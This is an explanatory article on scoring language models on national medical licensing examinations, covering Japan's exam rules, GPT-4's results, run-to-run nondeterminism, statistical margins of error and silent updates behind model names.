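# Testing closed language models on national medical licensing examinations: reproducibility, version changes and leaked questions

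## How a language model is given a medical licensing examination

A medical licensing examination is a test that a country requires medical graduates to pass before they can practise as doctors. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, researchers in many countries have given questions from these examinations to language models, the programs behind chatbots, and published the scores as evidence of medical knowledge. Many of the models tested are commercial and closed. An outsider can send text to a closed model, also called a black-box model, and read its answer, but cannot inspect its weights (the numbers set during training), its training data or how the company runs it.

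The company behind a black-box model can change or withdraw it, and after that nobody can repeat a test of it. Examination questions are also often public, so the company may have trained the model on them, and a high score may partly reflect memorization. Both problems were evident by March 2023, when Kasai, Kasai and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-4 and ChatGPT on Japanese Medical Licensing Examinations*, tested three of OpenAI's models on six years of the Japanese examination. The team included Japanese-speaking researchers in language processing and a practising cardiologist, and their paper describes the method in enough detail to show how such a test works.

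### The examinations

Students in Japan take one national examination, usually in the last of their six years at medical school. Those who pass receive a licence and start a two-year residency, and they get most of their hands-on clinical experience after that. The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) has three steps. Step 1 covers the foundational sciences, Step 2 clinical knowledge and Step 3 general medical practice, and candidates enter residency before they have finished all three. So a claim that a model "passed" refers to a single examination in Japan, but in the United States it may refer to one or more of the steps.

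A pass is a minimum standard, and most candidates reach it. In Japan, 9,139 of the 9,980 candidates who sat the examination on 7 and 8 February 2026 passed, according to *2026年 医師国家試験の合格率は91.6％！* (2026), a digest of government figures by the educational publisher Obunsha.

Since 2018 the Japanese examination has consisted of 400 items in six parts, A to F. An item is one question with its answer choices, nearly always five. Some items ask for two or three choices, and the candidate earns the point only by getting all of them right. If an item asks for two choices, marking one or three counts as an error, according to the instructions on the 2026 booklet for Part A (Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, 2026). A few items ask for a number.

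Parts B and E make up the required section, and the other four parts make up the general section. Each item in the general section is worth one point, for a total of 300. The required section has 100 items worth a total of 200 points, because each clinical item is worth three points and every other item is worth one.

To pass, a candidate must score at least 80% of the points in the required section, reach a separate pass mark in the general section, and select no more than three "prohibited choices", which are answers describing acts that doctors in Japan must strictly avoid. For example, offering to end a patient's life is a prohibited choice because euthanasia is illegal there. Removing the whole uterus of a patient who still hopes to have children is also prohibited if a workable alternative exists. The exams from 2018 to 2022 each contained between 26 and 40 prohibited choices.

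Kasai and colleagues give the pass mark for the general section as 70%, which is close for the earliest of their years, but the mark changes. It was 209 points out of 300 in 2021 and 230 in 2024, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's official notice of the 2024 results, *第118回医師国家試験の合格発表* (2024). *JMed48k* (2026), a collection of Japanese licensing questions for eleven health professions, also reports a rise of seven percentage points in the physicians' pass mark over those years, while the mark for clinical laboratory technologists was 60% in every year it covers. A model can therefore pass one year and fail another with the same accuracy. GPT-4 earned 74.9% of the general points on the 2023 paper, which was enough to pass that year but would not have been in 2024.

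The official answer key can also change after the exam. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *第119回医師国家試験の合格発表* (2025) accepts more than one choice for item 28 of Part E because the question was worded unclearly. In 2022 the ministry dropped items from the scoring, which reduced the total for the required section from 200 points to 197 and the total for the general section to 297. A researcher who marks a model against an early version of the key will get a slightly different total from one who uses the final version.

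### Tokens, services and version names

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Companies usually charge by the token, and the same text can take more tokens in one language than in another. Kasai and colleagues found that one of their prompts took 779 tokens in Japanese and 447 in English translation, because OpenAI's system split each Japanese character into several tokens.

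People can use a company's language model through a chat product or an API (application programming interface). A chat product, such as ChatGPT, is a web page or an app. The company adds its own instructions to what the user types, may connect the model to tools such as web search, and usually decides which version of the model replies. With an API, the researcher's code sends the text, the name of a model and a set of settings, and receives the model's answer as data. The API gives the researcher more control and a cleaner record, but much of the early work on licensing examinations used chat products. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of ChatGPT in medical licensing examinations in countries worldwide*, a plan for a systematic review, write that most researchers enter prepared questions directly into ChatGPT, then collect and score the replies.

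Anyone repeating a test needs to know whether a model name refers to a snapshot or is an alias. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, usually with a date or number in its name. An alias is a general name that the company can point to a newer snapshot at any time. The public ranking in *MedQA* (2026), by the model-testing company Vals AI, includes both a snapshot, "GPT 4o (2024-08-06)", and an alias, "Claude 3.5 Sonnet Latest". For ChatGPT, Kasai and colleagues report the undated name gpt-3.5-turbo and say they tested the models available on 31 March 2023. That date helps a reader work out which version they tested, but it doesn't make that version available again.

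A model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data is said to contain little or nothing. The cutoff can change while the product keeps its name. Liu and colleagues report that OpenAI announced in November 2023 that the cutoff had moved from September 2021 to January 2022 for ChatGPT's version 3.5, and to April 2023 for version 4. The researchers therefore planned to compare scores from before and after the announcement.

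Some developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, store and run them. Researchers who keep a copy of an open-weight model can still test it after its developer withdraws it, though the developer may disclose as little about training data as developers of closed models do.

### One run, from question to score

Kasai and colleagues took the questions and answers for 2018 to 2023 from the health ministry's website and kept them in the original Japanese. They avoided translated questions because medical practice depends on national law and institutions. On one item about the duties of Japan's public health centres, ChatGPT picked a duty that belongs to the quarantine stations. About a quarter of the items came with images such as X-rays. OpenAI's API did not accept images at the time, so GPT-4 and the other models received only the text of these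 items, which still counted towards their scores.

The models were GPT-3 (under the name text-davinci-003), ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and GPT-4. None of them had access to outside material during the test. Ahead of each question the researchers placed three worked examples with their answers, which they had drawn at random from the 2006 examination:

- Which point is not essential when explaining a human genome study to its participants? The answer is e, a guarantee that they will share in the results.
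- A 57-year-old man collapses in a manhole at a sewage plant, and so does the colleague who climbs in to save him. What are the two likely causes? The answer is a and b, lack of oxygen and hydrogen sulphide poisoning.
- A woman is 30 weeks pregnant and has almost no amniotic fluid. What is the most likely condition in the fetus? The answer is c, underdeveloped kidneys.

The examples are part of the prompt, the text given to the model, and involve no retraining. They show the model what form an answer should take, including for questions with two correct choices. The team tried variations of the procedure with ChatGPT, the cheapest of the three models. Having it translate each question into English before answering raised its score in most cases, for example from 120 to 142 points in the required section of 2023. Having it write out intermediate steps of explanation did not improve the score.

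A researcher who uses an API must also choose settings. The best known is temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token; at 0 it should always pick the most likely one. The researcher can also set the maximum length of the answer and, with recent models, whether the model generates reasoning before it answers. Turning reasoning on or off can affect the score more than switching to a rival model. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) compared three open-weight models for use inside a Japanese university hospital. Each model ran at temperature 0, with up to 32,768 tokens of output and one response per question. On the 2026 licensing examination, the model GLM-5.1 scored 481 of 500 points with reasoning on and 456 with it off.

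The researcher's program then extracts the answer, a letter or a number, from the model's reply. Kasai and colleagues scored by exact match, counting an answer only if it was identical to the key. This suits multiple-choice questions, and only a small number of replies in their test broke the format. Automatic scoring can go badly wrong on other kinds of question. In a test of Japanese mathematics problems that Enda and colleagues ran alongside the medical ones, GLM-5.1 scored 43% and the other two models about 90%. In 127 of the 250 problems, GLM-5.1 had not put its answer in the box where the grading program looked for it, but in 115 of those the last number it wrote was correct.

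Researchers also need a rule for scoring refusals, because safety training leads some models to decline certain medical or chemical questions. *Near-Saturation Accuracy and Safety-Driven Refusals of Frontier Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026), which tested models on Japan's examination for pharmacists, counted each refusal as a wrong answer in its overall score. An examiner would score a blank the same way, but this method is less obviously right for measuring knowledge.

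Last, the researcher adds up the points and compares them with the official marks. These are GPT-4's results:

| Year | GPT-4, required section | Pass mark | GPT-4, general section | Pass mark | Prohibited choices selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 161 of 200 | 160 | 221 of 299 | 208 | 0 |
| 2019 | 170 of 200 | 160 | 215 of 296 | 209 | 1 |
| 2020 | 168 of 197 | 158 | 219 of 299 | 217 | 0 |
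| 2021 | 173 of 200 | 160 | 225 of 300 | 209 | 0 |
| 2022 | 164 of 197 | 158 | 228 of 297 | 214 | 1 |
| 2023 | 170 of 200 | 160 | 221 of 295 | 220 | unknown |

Kasai and colleagues give the pass mark for the required section of the 2022 examination as 157. The correct figure is 158 (Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, *第116回医師国家試験の合格発表*, 2022), but the error does not change the outcome.

GPT-4 reached both pass marks in all six years, by as little as one point in 2018 and 2023. Its 2023 pass was judged on only two of the three conditions, because the team did not yet have the list of prohibited choices. The older models fell well short. ChatGPT never scored above 143 points in the required section, and in 2019 it selected five prohibited choices, enough to fail a candidate whatever the total. In one question, a dying man begs his doctor to let him die that day, and ChatGPT wrongly chose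 the reply in which the doctor agrees to help.

The researchers also calculated the score of an imaginary candidate who always chose the most popular answer among real candidates. On the 2022 examination, that candidate would have scored 195 and 287 points in the two sections. GPT-4, as of March 2023, passed weakly with 164 and 228.

Kasai and colleagues gave two warnings about these scores. They had used black-box APIs, so nobody could fully reproduce their results, and the results might change whenever OpenAI updated the service. OpenAI also had not documented its training data, so there was a risk of data leakage, meaning that the data already contained the questions, their answers or close copies of them, and that this had raised the scores. The team released all of the models' outputs, along with the questions and experimental settings, so that anyone could compare later answers with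 the originals. To address the risk of leakage, they included the 2023 exam, which candidates had sat that February and which the team believed was held after GPT-4 was trained. GPT-4 did about as well on it as on the earlier exams.

### The live examination and the dataset

The 2023 exam paper was a live examination, with new questions, a fixed length and a pass mark that the ministry had set for that sitting. Many of the scores that companies and researchers quote come instead from a fixed dataset of old questions. The most widely used in medicine is MedQA, a public collection of four-choice questions from the USMLE, with 1,273 questions in its standard test portion. A typical question describes a 27-year-old woman with a mutation in a chloride transporter and a history of bronchitis, and asks about a complication of the vitamin deficiency that her disease may cause.

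A percentage score on MedQA is not equivalent to passing any step of the USMLE. Researchers often compare it with two reference figures, 60% for a passing candidate and 87% for an expert, but both come from earlier research, not from an examining board's decision about these questions. MedQA is useful for comparing models because they all answer the same questions. However, it has been public since 2020, and Vals AI states that developers could have used it in training.

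Questions from a live examination soon become a dataset. Kasai and colleagues published their six years of questions as IgakuQA. Three years later, Enda and colleagues used the examination papers from 2018 to 2022 and noted that these had been public for years and were possibly in the training data.

### Scores in late 2026

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models on MedQA on 23 and 24 September 2026, using the same prompt and a temperature of 0. Because companies update their services without notice, they recorded the exact model identifier, settings and time of every request. Scores ranged from 67.5%, for a small Llama model from 2024, to 94.7%, for both Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Ten of the fourteen beat the 86.1% reported for GPT-4 in 2023. The confidence intervals of the top four models overlap, so these scores can't reliably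 rank them.

The fourteen included no Claude or Gemini models, and Vals AI has recorded scores above 94.7%. It stopped running MedQA on new models in April 2026 because it considered the scores saturated. At that point OpenAI's o1 had the highest score, 96.5%, and a dozen other models were above 95%.

Some of the lower scores in that ranking depend heavily on how the test was run. Vals AI lists Llama 4 Maverick at 43.3%, while Nananukul and Kejriwal measured 89.9% for the same open-weight model. The two tests used different selections of MedQA questions, but their scores for another model, GPT-OSS 120B, are within a point of each other, so the selection is unlikely to explain a 47-point gap. The prompt, the hosting service or the method of extracting answers is a more likely cause. Command R+ scored 2.65%, far below the 25% or so expected from blind guessing among four choices. Vals AI notes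 that this model sometimes left out the letter of its answer.

Results on whole national examinations have risen in the same way. A systematic review cited in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* found that GPT-4 averaged about 81% across several countries. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo (2026) tested versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, in twelve configurations, on Spain's January 2026 entrance examinations for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. These annual examinations are not licensing examinations but have a similar form. The best configuration answered 795 of the 839 items correctly, or 94.8%. Item difficulty for people correlated only moderately with item difficulty for the models (0.40), and García-Hidalgo cautions against treating such scores as equivalent to evidence of human competence.

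On the Japanese examination of February 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 191 of 200 points in the required section and 289 of 300 in the general section, where the pass marks were 160 and 224. Enda and colleagues gave it the images as well as the text. Its total was 96% of the available points, compared with 79% for GPT-4 in 2023. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest scores on the public ranking that Enda and colleagues cite, at 493 of 500. Both are closed models, available only as long as Anthropic and Google choose to serve them. The hospital's team ran Kimi K2.6 on its own server, so it can put the same 400 questions to the same weights again.

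## Why an unchanged model can get a different score

A researcher can send the same 400 questions to the same snapshot twice and get two different totals. Part of the difference comes from deliberate randomness, because language models usually pick their tokens partly at random. The rest comes from tiny rounding differences in the computers that run the model, which remain when the researcher turns this randomness off. Both reduce what *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility of large language models* (2025) calls "repeatability", the consistency of answers under identical conditions. The paper uses "reproducibility" for consistency when the conditions differ.

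### Sampling and temperature

Before each token, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard formula that turns logits into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. A small T widens the gaps between logits, so the token with the highest logit gets nearly all of the probability. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software just picks that token.

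Suppose a model is about to answer a five-choice item, and the letters a to e have logits of 2, 1.5, 0.5, 0 and −1. Ignoring all other tokens, the probabilities are:

| Temperature | a | b | c | d | e | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6% | 30.1% | 11.1% | 6.7% | 2.5% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 69.5% | 25.6% | 3.5% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 92.4% | 7.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86% |
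| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If the correct answer is b, the model earns the point in 30% of runs at temperature 1 and in none at temperature 0. A low temperature makes the score steadier but not necessarily higher. When a model reasons before it answers, it samples each token of the reasoning in the same way, and one different word early on can change the final answer.

### Why temperature 0 is not enough

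Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if the computer works from left to right, because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 both times. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

The order can vary because a server processes many users' requests together, in a batch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the graphics processors (GPUs) running the model split up their sums differently depending on batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. An outside researcher can't see or control this. Other people's requests can therefore change the last digits of the logits.

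Such a small change matters only when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it wrote "know". In another run on the same question, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so it wrote "have", and the two answers diverged from there.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open-weight Qwen model at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the team replaced the software with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. This result bears on a disagreement about why the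 order of addition changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changes to parallel threads that finish at unpredictable times, but Thinking Machines Lab argues that this plays no part in ordinary use of a language model, where the same batch always gives the same result.

Different hardware has a similar effect. Yuan and colleagues ran four small open-weight models at temperature 0 on twelve setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs and three batch sizes. Across the setups, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and about 1 point on a set of 500 problems. Storing numbers with more digits removed nearly all of the variation.

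Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can now avoid the problem. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how its developers added the fixed-order method to SGLang, a free program for serving models. The method is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds with it and 26 without. With a closed model, only the provider can make this change. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, and the log probabilities it returned for possible next tokens kept fluctuating around their averages.

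Setting the temperature to 0 may do little to make a model's answers more consistent. In *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* (2026), two closed models each classified the same 400 cases five times. The GPT model gave inconsistent answers on 16.5% of cases at temperature 0.1 and on 15.5% at temperature 0. The Gemini model did so on about 1% at both settings.

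### Seeds, fingerprints and missing settings

Some APIs accept a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. With the same seed and exactly the same probabilities, a model picks the same tokens. But a seed does not prevent rounding differences. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that these need a fix in the serving software.

OpenAI added a seed setting to its API in November 2023, along with a "system fingerprint", a code returned with each answer that identifies the configuration that produced it. The company promised only a best effort at repeatable output. A new fingerprint shows that something in the setup has changed, but a matching one doesn't guarantee the same answer. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, fixed the seed, set the temperature to 0 and repeated eight sets of 100 to 282 questions. Accuracy still varied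 by up to 15% between runs, according to the summary in *PromptResponse* (2026).

Some reasoning models no longer have a temperature setting. *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 could be set to 0 but GPT-5 had to be run without temperature control. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) also reports that users cannot set GPT-5's temperature. Other reasoning models still have the setting, and Enda and colleagues ran their three open-weight models at temperature 0 with reasoning on. Chat products may hide the setting, and *Performance of DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, ChatGPT 4o, and ChatGPT o1* (2026) reports finding none in ChatGPT. A paper that reports "temperature 0" for many models may not have achieved it for all of them, because a gateway that passes requests to many companies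 can drop a setting that a model does not support.

### How many answers change, and how far the total moves

The best recent measurement on a national medical examination is in *Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination* (da Silva, Roeder and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models five times each on the exam's 99 valid items, with the temperature at 0 wherever the API allowed it. GPT-5 had the widest spread, from 91 to 95 correct answers, while Claude Opus 4.1 got 91 every time and GPT-4o got 90. The median standard deviation between runs was 0.7 percentage points. The team shuffled the questions and answer choices before each run, so these figures include any effect of order as well as random variation in the models' answers.

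A model can get nearly the same total score each time it takes a test while changing many of its answers. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, GPT-3.5 scored between 201 and 208 out of 335 in five attempts, but kept only 67% to 79% of its answers from one attempt to the next. The same pattern holds for a much newer model on open-ended clinical questions. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times in each of four conditions. The model's overall score had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points, but it gave the same answer in all five runs for between 30% and 75% of the questions.

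An unchanged model can get different items right on each run while its total score changes little. If it has probability pᵢ of getting item i right, the variance of its total is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all items, so items that it always gets right or always gets wrong add nothing. Suppose that the model has a 50% chance of getting each of 80 items right on a 400-item examination, and is always right or always wrong on each of the other 320. Two runs will then differ on about 40 items, or 10% of the examination, but most of the gains and losses cancel out. The standard deviation of the total is √(80 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 4.5 items, which is 1.1 percentage points.

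The share of answers that change differs a great deal between tests:

- On 176 items from Spain's 2024 examination for specialist training, GPT-4o gave the same answer twice on 97.7% and o1 on 96.6%, according to *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance on the 2024 Spanish Competitive Medical Specialty Access Examination* (2026). Nine of the ten changed answers had been wrong the first time, and four of those became right.
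- On 237 items from China's licensing examination for nurses, the figure was 70.0% for GPT-4o and 86.9% for DeepSeek V3, according to *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* (2025).
- In *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling for thalassemia* (2026), ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking and three other models were 93% to 95% consistent on questions with one correct choice, but only 72% to 84% consistent on questions with several. Japan's examination includes some items of the second kind.

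GPT-4o scored 97.7% in the Spanish test and 70.0% in the Chinese test. Since both tested GPT-4o, the difference must come largely from the questions, the prompts, the settings or the version of GPT-4o used.

A model's answers also vary more on questions it gets wrong. *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry* (2025) asked each question ten times. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time on 82% of the questions it got right, but on only 26% of those it got wrong.

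Model size also affects how consistently a model answers. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked 14 small open-weight models each MedQA test question ten times. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times. One medical model, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, averaged 70.1% at a temperature of 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, but it was consistent on only 60% of the questions. At a temperature of 0.3, it was consistent on 88%. On a separate test of general knowledge, three larger models were consistent on at least 96% of questions at 0.3.

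A difference between results from two dates is hard to interpret. In *A critical assessment of using ChatGPT for extracting structured data from clinical notes*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran the closed snapshot gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 at temperature 0 on the same pathology reports in early April and mid-May 2023. The two sets of results agreed on 91.3% of the key attributes, such as tumour stage. The researchers attributed the difference to changes in the model, but ordinary run-to-run variation could have produced all of it. Several runs on each date would have helped to separate these explanations.

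Many researchers still run each model once. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) ran 13 "decision models" three times each. These models return a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. Between 92.3% and 100% of the answers were the same in all three runs. But the researchers ran each of their 15 configurations of ordinary language models only once, including the one with the top score of 96.9%.

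### The uncertainty from having only 400 items

Even a model that always gave the same answers would have an uncertain score, because the examiners could have set different questions. If a model answers a proportion p of n items correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). GPT-4 earned 79% of the points on the 2023 Japanese examination. For 400 equally weighted items, the standard error would be √(0.79 × 0.21/400), or about 2 percentage points, and the 95% interval would run from about 75% to 83%. Halving the width of that interval would require four times as many items.

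Repeated runs do little to narrow this interval. In the example with 80 coin-flip items, a model that averages 79% has a standard error of 2.0 points after one run. Averaging over unlimited runs would remove the variation between runs, but the standard error would still be 1.7 points. Only more questions can reduce it further.

Reports of repeated runs sometimes leave out the larger source of variation, which is the choice of questions. GPT-4o got 90 of 99 items right in all five Brazilian runs, so da Silva and colleagues give its 95% interval as 90.91% to 90.91%. This fairly describes the variation between runs, but an estimate of how GPT-4o would do on another examination of the same kind needs an interval of almost 6 points either way.

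The formula assumes that the questions are independent, as Freyer and colleagues also assume for MedQA. If several questions concern the same patient, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Comparing two models on the same questions requires a different calculation, because both answer the same easy and hard questions.

### GPT-4's narrow passes in Japan

Whether GPT-4 would pass the same paper again depends only on the variation between runs. Whether it would pass another paper of the same standard depends on the choice of items as well. Three of the section scores that Kasai and colleagues report were very close to the pass mark:

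| Section | GPT-4 | Pass mark | Smallest net loss that would mean failing | 95% margin for the choice of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, required | 161 | 160 | One three-point item, or two one-point items | ±17 points |
| 2020, general | 219 | 217 | Three items | ±15 points |
| 2023, general | 221 | 220 | Two items | ±15 points |

The margin of error is wider for the required section because half of its 100 items are worth three points. A three-point item contributes nine times as much variance as a one-point item, so the section is as informative as 80 equally weighted items. The weights also increase the variation between runs. If the model had an even chance of answering ten items of each kind correctly, and its other answers stayed the same, the standard deviation of the section score would be 5 points. GPT-4 passed this section of the 2018 exam by one point.

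The Brazilian results give a rough idea of the risk in 2023. Scaled to the 295 items of the general section, the standard deviation would be about 1.2 points for the median model and about 2.6 for GPT-5. If GPT-4's true average was 221, a repeat would fall below 220 about one time in nine with the smaller standard deviation and more than one time in four with the larger. But its true average is unknown, and might have been 218, with the model reaching 221 by chance.

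GPT-4 did not beat both pass marks by more than the 95% margin for the choice of items in any of the six years. It came closest in 2021, when it was 16 points above the pass mark in the general section and 13 above in the required section, with a margin of about 15 in each. The six years combined give stronger evidence: GPT-4's total score was 52 points above the pass marks in the general section, with a margin of 36, and 50 points above in the required section (using the ministry's own 2022 pass mark of 158), with a margin of 39. The results therefore support the claim that GPT-4 was somewhat above the passing standard on average, but not that it clearly passed in any particular year.

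A model's score needs a margin of error, even though human candidates sit the examination once and are licensed without one. The ministry has to make a decision about each candidate, and applying a fixed rule to one sitting is a practical way to do so. A researcher who writes that a model "passes" is instead making a general claim about the model, and can usually repeat the test cheaply.

### What repeated runs and majority votes add

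With repeated runs, a researcher can report how often the model passes instead of whether it passed once. At the usual 95% confidence level, a single pass excludes only a pass rate below 5%. Five passes in five runs exclude a rate below 55%, and twenty in twenty exclude a rate below 86%. Scores carry more information than passes, so Yuan and colleagues recommend running a model several times at a temperature above 0 and reporting the average score with error bars.

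A model's average score should include every run. In *Comparative analysis of multimodal large language models GPT-4o and o1 versus clinicians* (2026), o1 answered 90.7% of clinical case questions correctly in all five trials and 95.6% correctly in at least one. A researcher who counted only the best attempt at each question would report 95.6%, which is higher than the model's average across the five trials.

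Another approach is to ask each question several times and count only the most common answer. This majority vote makes the result steadier, but it also increases the chance that the model's most likely answer is the one counted, whether or not it is correct. If a model picks the right one of two plausible choices 60% of the time, a vote of three raises that to 65% and a vote of eleven to 75%. If it picks the right one 30% of the time, a vote of three lowers that to 22%. In the five-choice example at temperature 1, the model picks answer a 49.6% of the time, more than any other choice. A vote over many runs would almost always return a, so if the correct answer were b, the model would lose the point nearly every time.

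A majority-vote score therefore measures a different procedure from a single answer, at several times the cost, and researchers should not compare the two directly. The votes also help show which answers to trust. Pinhanez and colleagues found that Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, at a temperature of 0.7, was right on 79% of the questions it answered consistently, compared with 70% overall. But consistency does not guarantee accuracy. In the test with 400 questionnaire cases, the GPT model was inconsistent about fifteen times as often as the Gemini model at temperature 0, yet their most common answers were about equally accurate.

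## How a served model changes, and how outsiders can tell

The variation described so far occurs even when a model stays the same. Companies also change what they serve, so a researcher who requests the same model name from the same API a month later may be testing something different. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts these changes into three groups: changes to the model itself, changes to the system around it, and differences between products that share a model name, such as a chatbot and an API. A silent update is a change in behaviour that the company does not publicly tie to a named version and date.

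### What can change behind one name

The most obvious change is to the weights. A company can train a finished model further and serve the result under the old name. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did this with its V4 Flash model on 31 July 2026, and users kept sending requests to "deepseek-v4-flash". According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the new version had the same architecture and size as the preview it replaced and differed only in the last stage of training.

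A company can also quantize a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision, with fewer digits. This makes the model cheaper to run but slightly changes its answers. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, says it serves OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in the MXFP4 format. Its competitor Groq serves the same weights without stating the precision. Of the seven hosting services that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI publishes the precision of each model.

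A company can also change a served model without changing its weights, for example by editing the system prompt, which is text the company places ahead of whatever the user types. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Filters are separate programs that check questions or answers and may block them. Microsoft's Azure service by default applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not have. If the filter blocked an examination item about a drug overdose, for example, a researcher who counts refusals as errors would record a lower score for the same model weights.

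Routing determines which server, or even which model, handles a request. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse and went unnoticed for weeks. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. If those requests had been ten percentage points less accurate than the rest, an examination score would have fallen by 1.6 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

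If a model can search the web, its answers also depend on the search engine. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released healthcare configurations of four models, which search a dedicated index of medical sources, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). Adding a page to that index could change an answer even if the model stayed the same.

How well a model handles images can also change. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later it fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images, but kept their names. It advised users who send images to rerun their evaluations. About a quarter of the items on the Japanese licensing examination come with images, so a score from 23 September might not match one from 26 September. OpenAI announced the fix, so readers can tell which version a study tested, but only if the study gives the dates of its runs.

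### Ten releases under the name deepseek-chat

An alias can bring in all of these changes at once, because it moves from one model to another. DeepSeek's API offered the alias "deepseek-chat", and the company documented ten releases under it in about nineteen months:

| Date | Model behind "deepseek-chat" | Change that DeepSeek reported |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | Following instructions: 63.9% to 77.6% |
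| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | Mathematics problems: 55.0% to 71.0% |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | Merged with the company's coding model |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Mathematics problems (another set): 74.8% to 82.8% |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | New model generation |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Advanced science questions: 59.1% to 68.4% |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | One model for answers with and without reasoning |
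| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Less mixing of Chinese and English |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | None listed |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | None listed |

A researcher who used this alias from 15 to 30 September 2025 would have tested three models. Even "DeepSeek V3" could mean either the December 2024 version or the March 2025 version, which scored nine points higher on science questions.

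DeepSeek announced each of these updates with a version and a date, so anyone who knows when a test ran can work out which model it used. But a paper that gives only the name "deepseek-chat", or only the month of the test, may not contain enough information to identify the model.

In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the alias to V4 Flash and planned to retire it on 24 July. DeepSeek also changes what its newer names point to. Since 10 September, "deepseek-v4-flash" has pointed to the next model, V4.1 Flash. The main name for that model is "deepseek-flash", and on 17 October DeepSeek replaced the version behind it. The model's score without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many subjects, rose from 36.8 to 42.6.

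OpenAI has a similar alias, "chat-latest", which points to whichever model ChatGPT is using at the time. The company updated it on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, and recommends other models for products that depend on the API.

### What a pinned name guarantees

A researcher can avoid these moves by using the name of a snapshot, which is called pinning. The form of a name does not always show whether it is a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a snapshot. Anthropic dropped dates from its snapshot names with the 4.6 generation, and it calls the belief that the new names are aliases a common misconception.

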